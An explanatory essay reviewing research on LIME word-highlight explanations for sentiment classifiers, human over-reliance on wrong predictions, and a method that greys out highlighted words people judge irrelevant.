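# Greying out irrelevant words in AI highlight explanations: human judgements of relevance and over-reliance on wrong predictions

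## Word highlights, over-reliance and the idea of showing only relevant reasons

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of writing into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail, or favourable and hostile reviews. Often a person sees the program's prediction and then makes the final decision. To show that person why the program made its prediction, designers most commonly use a highlight explanation, which colours the words that most influenced the prediction. They hope this will help people notice when the program's reasons are bad, but in experiments people have often kept agreeing with wrong predictions. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested a remedy, which was to find out which words people consider relevant to the task and turn the other highlighted words grey.

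One of the movie reviews in the experiments praises a short musical film included as an extra on a DVD. The reviewer, who has seen more than two thousand sound films of the studio era, thinks nobody has ever sung on camera as well as the young Deanna Durbin does in this one. The reviewer also complains about the crap microphones of the 1930s and calls the film a cheap teaser, but the review as a whole is clearly positive. The classifier predicted that it was negative. One version of the display highlighted many words in the colour for "negative", including "this" and "to", neither of which indicates what the reviewer thought of the film. Even so, participants who saw displays of this kind were more likely to agree with the classifier than participants whose displays showed such words in grey.

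Lai and colleagues wanted a classifier that made enough mistakes to study, so they took BERT, a language model that was already small by the standards of 2023, and trained it on only 200 reviews. It classified 85.2% of the test reviews correctly, while the best systems at the time reached almost 95%.

### How LIME scores a word

The classifier outputs the probability, between 0 and 1, that a review is positive, and it predicts "positive" when that probability is above one half. A reader can't tell from this number which words led to it, and inspecting the program doesn't help much, because in a network like BERT the effect of each word depends on the words around it.

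Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, found a way to estimate each word's influence from outside. Their method, LIME, makes many copies of the text with a random selection of words deleted from each. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probabilities. Then it fits a linear model to those records, meaning a plain sum in which each word that is present adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Copies that still resemble the original count for more in the fit than copies with most of their words gone. In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

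Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]²

where z runs over the altered copies, f(z) is the classifier's probability for a copy, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy gets further from the original. To keep the result readable, LIME allows only a fixed number of words to have any weight at all. It first picks those words with a standard selection technique, the lasso, and then fits their weights.

For example, a classifier might give the invented review "this film is dull" a 0.10 probability of being positive. Deleting "dull" raises the probability to 0.60, deleting "this" raises it to 0.20, deleting both raises it to 0.70, and deleting "film" or "is" changes nothing. The linear model that fits these numbers starts at 0.70, subtracts 0.50 for "dull" and subtracts 0.10 for "this". A highlight display would colour "dull" dark red and "this" pale red. The pale red is accurate, even though it looks silly,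 because "this" does push the classifier slightly towards "negative".

In the movie experiments, the display coloured every occurrence of the ten words with the largest scores, blue for positive and red for negative, with darker shades for stronger influence. A review with eight blue words and two red ones would typically come with the prediction "positive". Participants who had to comment on the highlights read in their instructions that the prediction depends on which side gets more support overall. That is a fair summary of a linear model, but it also encourages people to count the coloured words, including irrelevant ones such as a red "to".

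The scores hold only for one text and close variants of it. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the classifier is strongly non-linear even there, no faithful linear explanation may exist. For example, if a classifier handles "not good" properly, what "good" contributes depends on whether "not" comes before it.

### Measuring reliance

Whether a display helps people is separate from whether its scores are accurate, and can be judged from the decisions people make. Lai and colleagues sort each decision by whether the AI was right and whether the person agreed with it.

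| | AI prediction correct | AI prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person agrees** | Appropriate agreement | Over-reliance |
| **Person disagrees** | Under-reliance | Appropriate disagreement |

Reliance is the share of all cases in which the person's final decision matches the AI's prediction. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong predictions that the person agrees with. Under-reliance is the share of the AI's correct predictions that the person disagrees with. The three percentages have different denominators, so they can change in ways that look odd at first.

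*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with ten yes-or-no decisions. The AI is right on seven of them, and the person agrees with the AI seven times. There are four possible outcomes, shown here with the over-reliance and under-reliance for each.

| Correct predictions accepted (of 7) | Wrong predictions accepted (of 3) | Reliance | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Right final decisions |
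|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 70% | 0% | 0% | 10 |
| 6 | 1 | 70% | 33% | 14% | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | 70% | 67% | 29% | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 70% | 100% | 43% | 4 |

The same level of reliance can go with anything from perfect decisions to decisions worse than a coin flip, so a fall in reliance is not in itself an improvement. Take a person who accepts all ten predictions and so gets seven right. A new display makes this person more suspicious, and now they accept only seven. If the three they reject are all correct, as in the bottom row of the table, reliance drops by 30 points and accuracy falls from 70% to 40%, while over-reliance stays the same.

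A fall in over-reliance is better news, though still not enough. If the person rejects one wrong prediction and one correct one, over-reliance goes from 100% to 67%, and they still get exactly seven right. How the gains and losses trade off depends on how often the AI is right. Call that share p. The person's accuracy is then

p × (1 − under-reliance) + (1 − p) × (1 − over-reliance)

For a classifier that is right 85% of the time, cutting over-reliance by ten percentage points raises accuracy by 1.5 points. A rise of just two points in under-reliance lowers it by 1.7, which more than cancels that gain. Lai and colleagues used tests in which half the predictions were wrong, to get enough wrong ones, and this gives the two kinds of error equal weight. An improvement in accuracy that comes from lower over-reliance would therefore look larger in their experiments than in everyday use of the same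 classifier.

Researchers define over-reliance differently. For Schoeffer and colleagues, a person over-relies when they agree with the AI more often than it is correct. By that standard nobody in the table over-relies, not even the person who accepted every wrong prediction, though that person does over-rely under the case-by-case definition. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found ten that used the case-by-case approach, which they call the traditional view.

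This measure does not distinguish between following the AI and merely agreeing with it. Someone who skims the Durbin review, notices "crap" and "cheap" and concludes that it is negative would have made the same mistake without the AI, but the measure still counts them as over-reliant. Many newer studies avoid this problem by asking for an answer both before and after showing the prediction, but the movie experiments recorded only a final answer. The problem matters less when comparing two displays. If participants are assigned to displays at random, both groups should contain about as many careless readers, so a sizeable difference in over-reliance between them is hard to explain by anything except the display.

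### Highlights that are faithful and look irrelevant

The red "this" and "to" may well reflect what the model used rather than a fault in LIME. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader. An explanation can have either one without the other.

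Ribeiro and colleagues give a good example of highlights that are faithful but implausible. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it got 94% of unseen messages right. When they ran LIME on one of its predictions, the highlighted words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group, so the classifier had learned to use it. The highlights accurately showed that the classifier was relying on irrelevant words, which made them the most useful information on the screen for anyone deciding whether to trust it. Something similar could explain "this" and "to" in the Durbin review, since chance patterns in common words can easily occur in a set of 200 training reviews.

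Jacovi and Goldberg describe the reverse case, a hypothetical display that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking displays, distrust the others and make better decisions, even though the highlights would contain no information about how the model reached its answer. Better decisions therefore don't prove that an explanation is faithful. People's opinions of the explanation don't prove it either, because a person who could tell by looking whether a highlight matched the model's workings would not need the highlight. One proper test of faithfulness is to delete the words with the highest scores and check whether the prediction changes.

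When people say which words are relevant, they are judging plausibility. If they then make better decisions with the irrelevant words greyed out, this shows only that the display has become more useful. It has probably become slightly less faithful, because grey still marks a word as one the model used but no longer shows the direction of its influence. Removing the highlight altogether would make the display less faithful still. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and none will pass a strict test on every input. On that view, a small loss can be acceptable, depending on what the explanation is for, but someone looking for faults in the classifier needs to see words like "Posting" in full colour.

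### Why people mention only some causes

The idea of playing down some of the reasons comes from research on how people explain things to each other. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 social science publications on the subject, and one of its main findings is that people rarely give or expect the complete cause of an event. For example, psychologists have run experiments with a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car crash. The story contains over 20 events and 30 causes that all bear on the accident, but people who explain the crash mention only a few of them.

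The choice depends partly on what sets the event apart from similar ones. Asked why the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, people prefer "faulty seals" to "oxygen in the atmosphere", although the explosion needed both, because oxygen is there at every launch and faulty seals are not. The choice also depends on who is explaining. Miller quotes the philosopher Hanson's example of a road death with four correct explanations: a physician would cite haemorrhage, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a defect in the brakes, and a town planner the tall shrubbery at the turning.

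A plain LIME display ranks words by the size of their effect and shows the top ten, whatever the reader wants to know. The psychologist Bertram Malle divides explaining into two processes, gathering the reasons and communicating them, which is a social process that depends on the explainer's goals. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, apply this distinction to AI and conclude that existing techniques mostly address the first process and leave the second almost unexplored. Lai and colleagues attempt the second by using LIME to gather the reasons and people's judgements of relevance to decide which stay prominent. The resulting selective explanation emphasises only those of the model's reasons that people are predicted to find relevant.

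Borrowing from human habits is awkward here because people explain things for many purposes. Malle's list includes passing on knowledge, but also winning trust and making somebody else look irrational. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) has a similar list, which includes learning, teaching, blame, justification and persuasion. It also includes letting the listener check that the explainer is right, which is what a person needs when a classifier may be wrong. People don't usually choose their reasons for that purpose; a doctor defending a diagnosis, for example, mentions the symptoms that fit. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that human explanations are rarely meant to help the listener find flaws in the explainer, and that this may conflict with the aim of making AI explanations more human.

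So greying out could either increase or reduce over-reliance. It could hide the silly reasons that would have made a reader doubt a wrong prediction, so that the prediction looks more credible. But it could help if the words that people find relevant point to the right answer more often than the other words do. For the Durbin review, the effect depends on which words are red. If most of the red is on words like "this" and "to", greying them out weakens the case for "negative", the wrong prediction. If most of it is on "crap" and "cheap", those words stay red and the prediction looks better supported than it did before.

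## What plain word highlights add to a person's judgement

Greying out some of the highlighted words is useful only if it works better than ordinary highlights. Researchers have tested ordinary highlights on judging whether a product review is favourable, which most people do well, and on telling genuine hotel reviews from invented ones, which people do about as well as random guessing.

### Product reviews

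Many early studies credited explanations with better decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed eight such tasks and found that in each one the AI would have done better alone than with the people it was helping. In that situation, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their score, whether or not they have understood it.

Bansal and colleagues chose reviews on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In a pilot, participants working alone judged 87% of beer reviews and 85% of book reviews correctly. For each product, the researchers then picked 50 reviews, of which their classifier, a refined version of BERT called RoBERTa, got 42 (84%) right. Participants who always copied the AI would score 84%, and a bonus for scores over 90% gave them a reason to aim higher.

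Each condition had about 100 crowd workers. One group worked alone. A second saw the prediction and the classifier's confidence, meaning its own estimate of the chance that it was right. Four more groups saw highlights as well:

- words that supported the prediction, and no others;
- words for both sides, as in the movie displays;
- an adaptive display, which coloured both sides when confidence was low and one side when it was high;
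- the same adaptive display, but with phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand in place of LIME's words.

On beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right. When they saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, they got 89% right, which was better than either people or the AI did alone. With one-sided highlights added, they got 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No version of the highlights did significantly better than the prediction and confidence alone on either product.

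That flat average combines two opposite effects. On beer reviews, one-sided highlights made people more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, a person who answers incorrectly when the classifier is wrong has agreed with it, so this drop in accuracy is a rise in over-reliance. The researchers had also seen this over-reliance in a pilot study, where it was weaker with two-sided highlights. They suspect that a reader who sees only a favourable opening highlighted may stop there and miss the complaint at the end.

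On book reviews, by contrast, one-sided highlights raised accuracy on the wrong predictions by 5% compared with confidence alone. Most of the classifier's mistakes were on reviews that most people judged correctly by themselves, and participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues think that people noticed some obvious mistakes and became wary. They may be right, but each set contained only eight wrong predictions, so one or two odd reviews could shift the result in either direction.

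The classifier's confidence was also a good guide to where it made mistakes. Half of the reviews in each set had a confidence below roughly 89%. The classifier was right on 18 of those 25 reviews, and on 24 of the 25 above that threshold. A participant could therefore get most of the available help by ignoring the highlights and reading the low-confidence reviews carefully.

Among participants who judged beer reviews, 53% found the hand-picked phrases useful, compared with 38% for LIME's words, yet their decisions were no better. People clearly can prefer more plausible highlights without making better decisions, which is discouraging for efforts to improve highlights by making them more sensible. The comparison with greying isn't exact, because the hand-picked phrases replaced the model's reasons altogether.

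### Invented hotel reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, a task people find close to impossible. Both researchers later worked on *Selective Explanations*. The 1,600 reviews covered 20 Chicago hotels. Half were genuine reviews from TripAdvisor, and paid crowd workers had made up the other half. A simple linear classifier based only on which words occur got 87% of the 320 test reviews right. In each group, 80 participants judged 20 reviews each, so every test review received five judgements.

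| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| The review only | 51.1% |
| The prediction | 61.9% |
| The prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The prediction and highlights | 72.5% |
| The prediction and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| (The classifier alone) | 87% |

The highlights used shades of blue to mark the ten words with the largest weights, but did not show which answer each word supported. Showing them with the prediction gave a gain of more than ten points over showing the prediction alone, so highlights seem to have worked very well here.

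Lai and Tan then highlighted ten words picked at random. These highlights also made people follow the AI significantly more than the prediction alone did. Reliance was 73.4% with random highlights and 78.7% with real ones. Lai and Tan read the gap as a sign that people found the real weights useful, beyond a placebo effect.

Their own numbers leave room for doubt. With q for the share of predictions that are wrong, the definitions of reliance and accuracy together give

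over-reliance = (reliance − accuracy + q) / 2q

With real highlights, the acceptance rate for wrong predictions is (0.787 − 0.725 + 0.13) / 0.26, or about 74%. The same figures imply that people accepted about 79% of the correct predictions. They barely distinguished correct predictions from wrong ones, and Lai and Tan found no statistically significant difference between the two rates in this group. Accuracy rose because the classifier was far more accurate than the participants, so agreeing with it was usually right. In a test where half the predictions are wrong, like the one Lai and colleagues used for movie reviews, the same acceptance rates would give about 53% correct decisions.

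When Lai and Tan told participants that the AI was about 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing, they followed it more than when they were told nothing about its accuracy. The effect disappeared only when they were also told that this meant being correct 5 times out of 10.

### How much an explanation could add

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) re-analysed both experiments to find the most an explanation could have contributed. Knowing this limit makes it possible to tell whether a disappointing result is due to the people or to the task.

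The analysis starts from an imaginary perfect reader, who knows how often every combination of clues goes with each answer and always picks the likelier one. Highlights can't improve this reader's judgement, because a program computes them from the text and the prediction, and the reader already gets everything out of both. If highlights help real people, it must be because people miss or misjudge something in the text.

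How much do they miss? Write R(clues) for the accuracy the perfect reader would reach with only those clues. Three differences then matter:

- R(text) − R(no clues) is the total room for improvement over always giving the commoner answer.
- R(text) − R(human decision) is the room that remains once a person has decided without an explanation. The perfect reader sees only that person's decision here, and makes the best possible use of it.
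- R(human decision and highlights) − R(human decision) is the part of the remaining room that the highlights could fill directly, without another look at the text.

For hotel reviews, explanations had plenty of room to improve people's decisions. Decisions made without explanations were about 10 points better than guessing, a fifth of the total possible improvement. Highlights and similar reviews could each have provided between 26% and 39% of the remaining improvement. For product reviews, the third difference was about zero for every kind of highlight except one-sided highlights on book reviews, the same condition in which Bansal and colleagues saw people do better on wrong predictions.

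The effects on real participants are consistent with this. Guo and colleagues estimate that highlights on hotel reviews produced a gain of 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 13. On product reviews, the effects ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of one. They argue that anyone who had done this analysis beforehand would have expected the beer and book experiments to fail. This is probably because people who read English already know that "dull" is a bad sign and take it into account without a highlight.

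These estimates of room are rough. No two reviews are alike, so Guo and colleagues had to group similar ones to count how often a clue went with an answer, and each product set has only 50 reviews. The hotel data did not include the highlights that participants saw, so the researchers generated new ones from the original instructions. In the random condition, the new highlights therefore fell on different words. The measured effects on people don't depend on the grouping or the new highlights.

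The random highlights gained 7 points, with an interval from 3 to 10. They carry no information about the classifier's reasons, so the gain can't have come from understanding those reasons. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, splits the shortfall in a person's decisions into two losses. One comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. The other, called discrimination loss, comes from following it in the wrong cases. Participants who saw only a prediction followed an 87% accurate classifier too rarely, so any nudge towards agreement would reduce the first loss without changing the second.

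The advantage of real highlights over random ones may also come from people agreeing with the AI more often. Reliance was 5.3 points higher with real highlights. If people had simply agreed that much more often, whether or not the AI was right, accuracy would have risen by about 5.3 × (0.87 − 0.13), or 3.9 points. It actually rose by about three. The hotel experiment therefore gives little reason to think that people learned from the highlights when to disagree, which is the skill they need to avoid over-reliance.

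### Whether highlights can settle the answer

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who had both worked on the beer and book experiments, argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path, a person can check whether the path crosses a wall. If it answers a question about Einstein's birthplace with "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that names the town, a person can verify the answer by reading that sentence.

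Highlights on a review don't show whether the AI's prediction is correct. Fok and Weld invent a film review that opens by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. If an AI predicts "positive" and highlights the opening, the highlighted words support the prediction but don't reveal that it is wrong. Highlights can also look silly when the prediction is correct, and a reader who rejects it for that reason makes a new error. Even a reader who avoids this mistake still has to judge the review from scratch.

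Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. By their count, explanations allowed verification in five, and those were the only tasks where explanations clearly helped people and AI together outperform either alone. The pattern is impressive, but they sorted the tasks themselves, after the results were known. Guo and colleagues object to the theory itself, arguing that being able to verify an answer matters only when the explanation directly reveals the truth. In their view, less informative signals can also help if they steer people towards what they already know. For instance, a warning that the AI is unreliable may prompt a closer reading.

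The two review experiments mostly fit Fok and Weld's theory. The highlights didn't establish whether the AI was right, and they brought no overall gain on product reviews. On hotel reviews, people remained well below the AI's 87% accuracy. But the theory doesn't by itself explain why highlights increased over-reliance for beer reviews and reduced it for book reviews.

### The effort of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) treat over-reliance as a choice. Agreeing with an answer takes no effort but checking it does, and people weigh that effort against what they stand to gain from being right. An explanation should then reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task unaided.

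In five studies, 731 people had to find the true exit of a maze from four candidates. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its path, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. On easy and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance. On hard mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy.

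The other studies varied the effort and the reward. A path written in words ("left, up, right") led to more over-reliance than a highlighted one. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version. Raising the bonus from one cent to 50 cents per correct maze also reduced over-reliance. In the last study, people put a higher money value on easy-to-follow explanations and on explanations for hard mazes.

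This account explains the product review results well. Participants needed around 17 seconds for each review, and they would have to read it anyway to check whether the highlighted words represent it fairly. Highlights therefore save almost no effort, so they shouldn't change people's judgements much.

The theory explains the hotel-review results less well, because it gives no reason why random highlights, which make checking no easier, should increase agreement. In the mazes, paths written out in words were also hard to use, but they did not raise over-reliance above the level for predictions alone. However, a patient person can always solve a maze, while the hotel participants had no reliable way to check anything. Every wrong maze path also contained visible proof of the error, which word highlights do not provide. The maze results therefore show what an explanation can do when people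 can check the answer, which is rarely possible in text classification.

### Contrast with what the reader already knows

A third account starts from the fact that highlights describe the classifier, not the world. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) separate three things a person might want to know: the true answer, the model's answer, and whether the two differ. They prove that once a person has seen the prediction, an explanation derived only from the model can't improve their knowledge of the true answer or of the model's error, unless they bring some intuition about the task. The proof assumes that the prediction is the best answer the model can produce, so the explanation can't contain a better one.

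Their example is an alien who doesn't understand human language and has to sort articles by topic. If the model highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model connects this string of characters with sport, but can't tell whether the connection is sensible. A human reader can compare the highlight with intuitions about relevance (whether the word should matter at all) and mechanism (whether it points in the direction the model assigns to it). The reader can spot errors when the highlight conflicts with either intuition.

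Chen and colleagues tested the role of intuition with 242 people, who predicted from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Some participants saw the two attributes labelled only as "feature A" and "feature B", which put them in roughly the alien's position. They agreed with the AI 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for people who saw the real names. In the hotel review task, people also lacked useful intuitions and accepted most of what the AI told them.

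The experiment also isolated the effect of the explanation among the 70 participants who held the expected beliefs about income. When the AI made the prediction they would have made and highlighted education for the expected reason, they agreed in 90.71% of cases. When it made the same prediction but highlighted age, pointing in the wrong direction, agreement was only about seven points lower, at 83.57%. Agreement fell to 25% or less when the prediction contradicted their expectations, but Chen and colleagues point out that this drop would have occurred even if participants had ignored the explanations. People do notice when an AI contradicts their intuition, but a contradictory reason reduces their agreement much less than a contradictory answer does. The study measured agreement with invented predictions, not accuracy, so it can't show whether noticing a bad reason leads to better decisions.

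Other evidence suggests that few people look for such clashes. Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used the AI. In the sample of answers they coded, 138 people mentioned using the explanations. Only 17 had used them to check the AI's reasoning, including one who found that "Marvin [the AI] focuses on the wrong points at times". Another 29 had used them to read faster. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants thought aloud while making decisions. Explanations based on features, such as highlighted words, increased over-reliance without improving decisions, while explanations based on similar examples worked better. The researchers attributed this to how each type engaged people's intuitions about the outcome, the features and the AI's limits.

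Of the three accounts, this one gives the clearest reason to try greying. Readers have the intuitions they need to judge product reviews, but when a display colours "to" and "terrible" alike, they have to compare the highlights with those intuitions themselves, and most don't. Greying does part of that comparison in advance. It also adds people's beliefs about the task, which the model alone could not supply, and Chen and colleagues recommend building more knowledge of that kind into explanations.

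The benefit depends on those beliefs being right. In the hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" was a sign that a review was invented, because writers who make up a stay tend to name the city and leave out details such as the street. Most people would call the word irrelevant, so a display that followed their judgement would grey out a useful clue.

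## How the irrelevant words are found and greyed out

Greying requires a way to tell which highlighted words people would call relevant, including in reviews nobody has judged. Lai and colleagues do this in two steps. In the input step, people judge words in ten reviews. In the selection step, a small program, which they call the belief prediction model, is trained on those judgements and selects which highlighted words in other reviews to grey out. This program is separate from the classifier and changes only the display, not the classifier's predictions.

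### The classifier and its mistakes

The reviews come from a public collection of 50,000 IMDb reviews, half of them positive and half negative. Lai and colleagues randomly drew 200 reviews for training the classifier, 500 for picking the ten used in the input step, and 500 for testing. They put a linear layer on top of BERT to turn its output into a prediction, and ran 200 training steps with 128 reviews in each, so each of the 200 training reviews was used about 128 times. This repetition makes the classifier even more likely to learn chance patterns in common words.

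An accuracy of 85.2% means the classifier got 426 of the 500 test reviews right and 74 wrong. The experiments drew their reviews from this test set, so they had only those 74 mistakes to use. One of the best classifiers of 2023, at 95%, would have made only about 25. The weak training also gave the method more irrelevant highlights to grey out, since a better classifier would probably rely less on words like "this". The mistakes a better classifier still made would probably fall on reviews that people find hard too.

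### Picking ten reviews for people to judge

People won't judge words for hours, so the ten reviews should contain as many as possible of the words that influence the classifier. SP-LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published together with LIME, is a rule for picking such texts. It begins by running LIME on a large set of texts and giving each word j a weight:

I(j) = √( Σ |W(i, j)| )

Here W(i, j) is the LIME score of word j in text i, and the sum runs over all the texts. The square root keeps very common words from dominating. If one word's scores add up to nine times another's, it gets only three times the weight.

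The coverage of a set of texts is the total weight of the words that LIME highlights in at least one of them, with each word counted once. There are about 250 billion billion ways to pick ten reviews out of 500, too many to compare, so SP-LIME picks one review at a time, always the one that adds most to the coverage. This greedy method is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

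Suppose, as an invented example, that there are three reviews and these weights:

- Review A has "this" (6), "dull" (4) and "acting" (3), a total of 13.
- Review B has "this" (6), "dull" (4) and "plot" (1), a total of 11.
- Review C has "superb" (3) and "music" (2), a total of 5.

SP-LIME takes A first. B has the second-highest total, but after A it would add only "plot", worth 1. C adds 5, so SP-LIME takes C.

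The rule for picking reviews does not depend on whether a word is relevant. If "this" often sways the classifier, it gets a high weight, which helps because people then see the kind of irrelevant word that should be greyed out. The rule also does not depend on whether the predictions are right, which is a weakness. The classifier was correct on eight of the ten reviews picked, so people saw few of the words that lead to mistakes.

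Ribeiro and colleagues had earlier used SP-LIME to collect similar judgements, but to improve the classifier rather than change its display. Crowd workers looked at ten newsgroup messages, each with ten words from its explanation, and marked words that the classifier should stop using. Over three rounds, they removed 200 words on average when SP-LIME had picked the messages, compared with 157 when the messages were picked at random. After the researchers retrained the classifier without those words, it was better at telling atheist from Christian websites that it had not seen in training.

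### Two ways of asking

With open-ended input, people read a review without highlights and type the words they find important for judging it. With critique-based input, they see the ten highlighted words and click "agree" or "disagree" for each. Typing takes more effort, but it can identify words that LIME did not highlight.

One of the ten reviews recommends a science-fiction film to anyone who wants to laugh at it. The critique form listed "not", "bad", "good", "movie", "fun", "overall", "cheesy", "was", "annoying" and "watch". For each word, people answered whether it was an important indicator for the side shown by its colour. Their one answer had to cover both whether the word matters and whether it points in the right direction. The reviewer mentions bad acting only to say that it wasn't that bad. Someone who sees "bad" in red and clicks "disagree" might mean that the word is irrelevant,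 or that it matters but the reviewer is denying it.

Lai and colleagues found that people tended to disagree with words that pointed against the overall sentiment of the review, even if the colour was right for the word itself. In a positive review, for example, they might reject a red "annoying". A "disagree" was therefore poor evidence that a word was irrelevant, so the researchers left the "disagree" answers out when they trained the belief prediction model. This was a loss, because the instructions had told participants that pointing out wrong words behind wrong predictions would be especially useful. Asking about relevance and direction separately might have saved those answers.

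### From a few judgements to a prediction for any word

Ten reviews can't include every word that LIME might highlight in the other reviews. The belief prediction model handles new words by comparing them with the words people have already judged. For this it uses GloVe, a published list that assigns each word a vector, here a row of 100 numbers. The numbers come from counts of which words occur near each other in a huge body of text, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors.

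The closeness of two words' vectors only roughly matches how people judge the words. *A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, 2025) compared the closeness of vectors with people's ratings of word pairs. For the 100-number vectors from 2014, the rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.68 with ratings of how related two words were, but only 0.30 with ratings of how similar their meanings were. Vectors of this kind are better at showing that two words belong to the same topic than that they mean the same thing.

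The belief prediction model is a logistic regression, one of the simplest ways to turn numbers into a probability:

P(word is relevant) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + θ · v))

In this formula, v is the word's vector, θ is a list of 100 weights and b is a constant. The expression θ · v multiplies each number in the vector by its weight and adds up the results. Training finds values of θ and b that give high probabilities to words labelled relevant and low ones to words labelled irrelevant. With the usual cut-off, a highlighted word turns grey if its probability of being relevant is below 0.5.

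The relevant labels are the words a person typed or agreed with. With the "disagree" answers gone, the program gets the irrelevant labels by randomly drawing the same number of words from those the person did not select in the ten reviews. This method, called negative sampling, works because most words in a review, such as "the" and "was", give little indication of whether the reviewer liked the film. But if someone forgets to type "dreadful", the program may draw that word and wrongly treat it as irrelevant.

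Lai and colleagues chose logistic regression because simple models can learn from few examples. They put the number of labels at about 100 per person, which fits critique-based input, but people who typed their words gave only about a fifth as many, or little more than 20. Neither number is enough to determine 101 unknowns. Standard software handles this by penalising large weights. The model then behaves roughly like a simpler rule that treats a new word as relevant if its vector is closer to the average of the relevant words than to the average of the irrelevant ones.

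The model skips words that have no vector. For example, the 2014 vectors don't include "covid". Carlson and colleagues found more than 700,000 new words when they built a 2024 version from the same kinds of sources. The missing words hardly matter for the movie experiments, because the reviews date from 2011 or earlier, but they would matter for reviews written today.

### An invented example

For example, suppose each word has a vector of only two numbers. A participant marked "dull" (0.9, 0.2) and "brilliant" (0.8, 0.1) as relevant, and the program drew "the" (0.1, 0.9) and "scene" (0.2, 0.5) as irrelevant. Training gives the weights θ = (4, −3) and the constant b = −0.7. For "dull", the sum is −0.7 + 4 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.2 = 2.3, which corresponds to a 0.91 probability of being relevant. For "the", the sum is −3.0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.05.

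The classifier wrongly predicts "negative" for a new review: "This sequel is not tedious, and the ending is superb." LIME highlights four words in the review.

| Word | Original colour | Vector | Sum | Probability of being relevant | New colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| this | red | (0.1, 0.8) | −2.7 | 0.06 | grey |
| not | red | (0.3, 0.7) | −1.6 | 0.17 | grey |
| tedious | red | (0.9, 0.1) | 2.6 | 0.93 | red |
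| superb | blue | (0.8, 0.2) | 1.9 | 0.87 | blue |

The participant never judged "tedious" or "superb", but both have vectors close to those of words the participant marked, so they keep their colours. The original display had three red words and one blue, which made "negative" look well supported. The new display has one red and one blue, so a reader has more reason to doubt the prediction.

The new display also contains a mistake. "Tedious" is still red, although the reviewer says the film isn't tedious, and the display has greyed out the word that shows this.

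### What a model of single words misses

The real system made the same kind of mistake. Lai and colleagues list the ten words it greyed out most often for each form of input. Both lists include "this", "is", "movie", "and", "cast" and "story", mostly as one would hope, but they also include "not" and "no". The list for open-ended input has "best" and "like", and the list for critique-based input has "bad".

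People would probably have kept several of these words. In a set of movie-review sentences used for *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024), the eight words that people most often marked as reasons for their judgement included "best" and "bad", but also "movie" and "film", so people sometimes choose filler too. The lists of greyed words also favour common words, because a word that LIME often highlights has more chances to be greyed out. They don't show what share of the time "best" was greyed out. Still, participants who gave open-ended input often typed "good" and "great", and a model that had generalised correctly from those words should rarely grey out "best".

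Negation is harder to fix because more labels would not solve it. GloVe gives "not" the same vector everywhere, so the belief prediction model must either keep it in every review or grey it out in every review. Both are wrong for some reviews, since the word is decisive in "not tedious" but irrelevant in "I had not heard of the director". According to the survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), a negated positive word tends to become negative, though less so than a plain negative word, while a negated negative word tends to become less negative but not positive. Greying out "not" can therefore hide a reversal in "not good" and a softening in "not bad".

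The same limitation can leave a misleading highlight in place. In the Durbin review, "crap" describes the microphones of the 1930s, not the film. But the word is usually relevant in a movie review, so a model that processes words one at a time is likely to keep it red. A model would need to use the rest of the sentence to detect that this complaint has little to do with the verdict.

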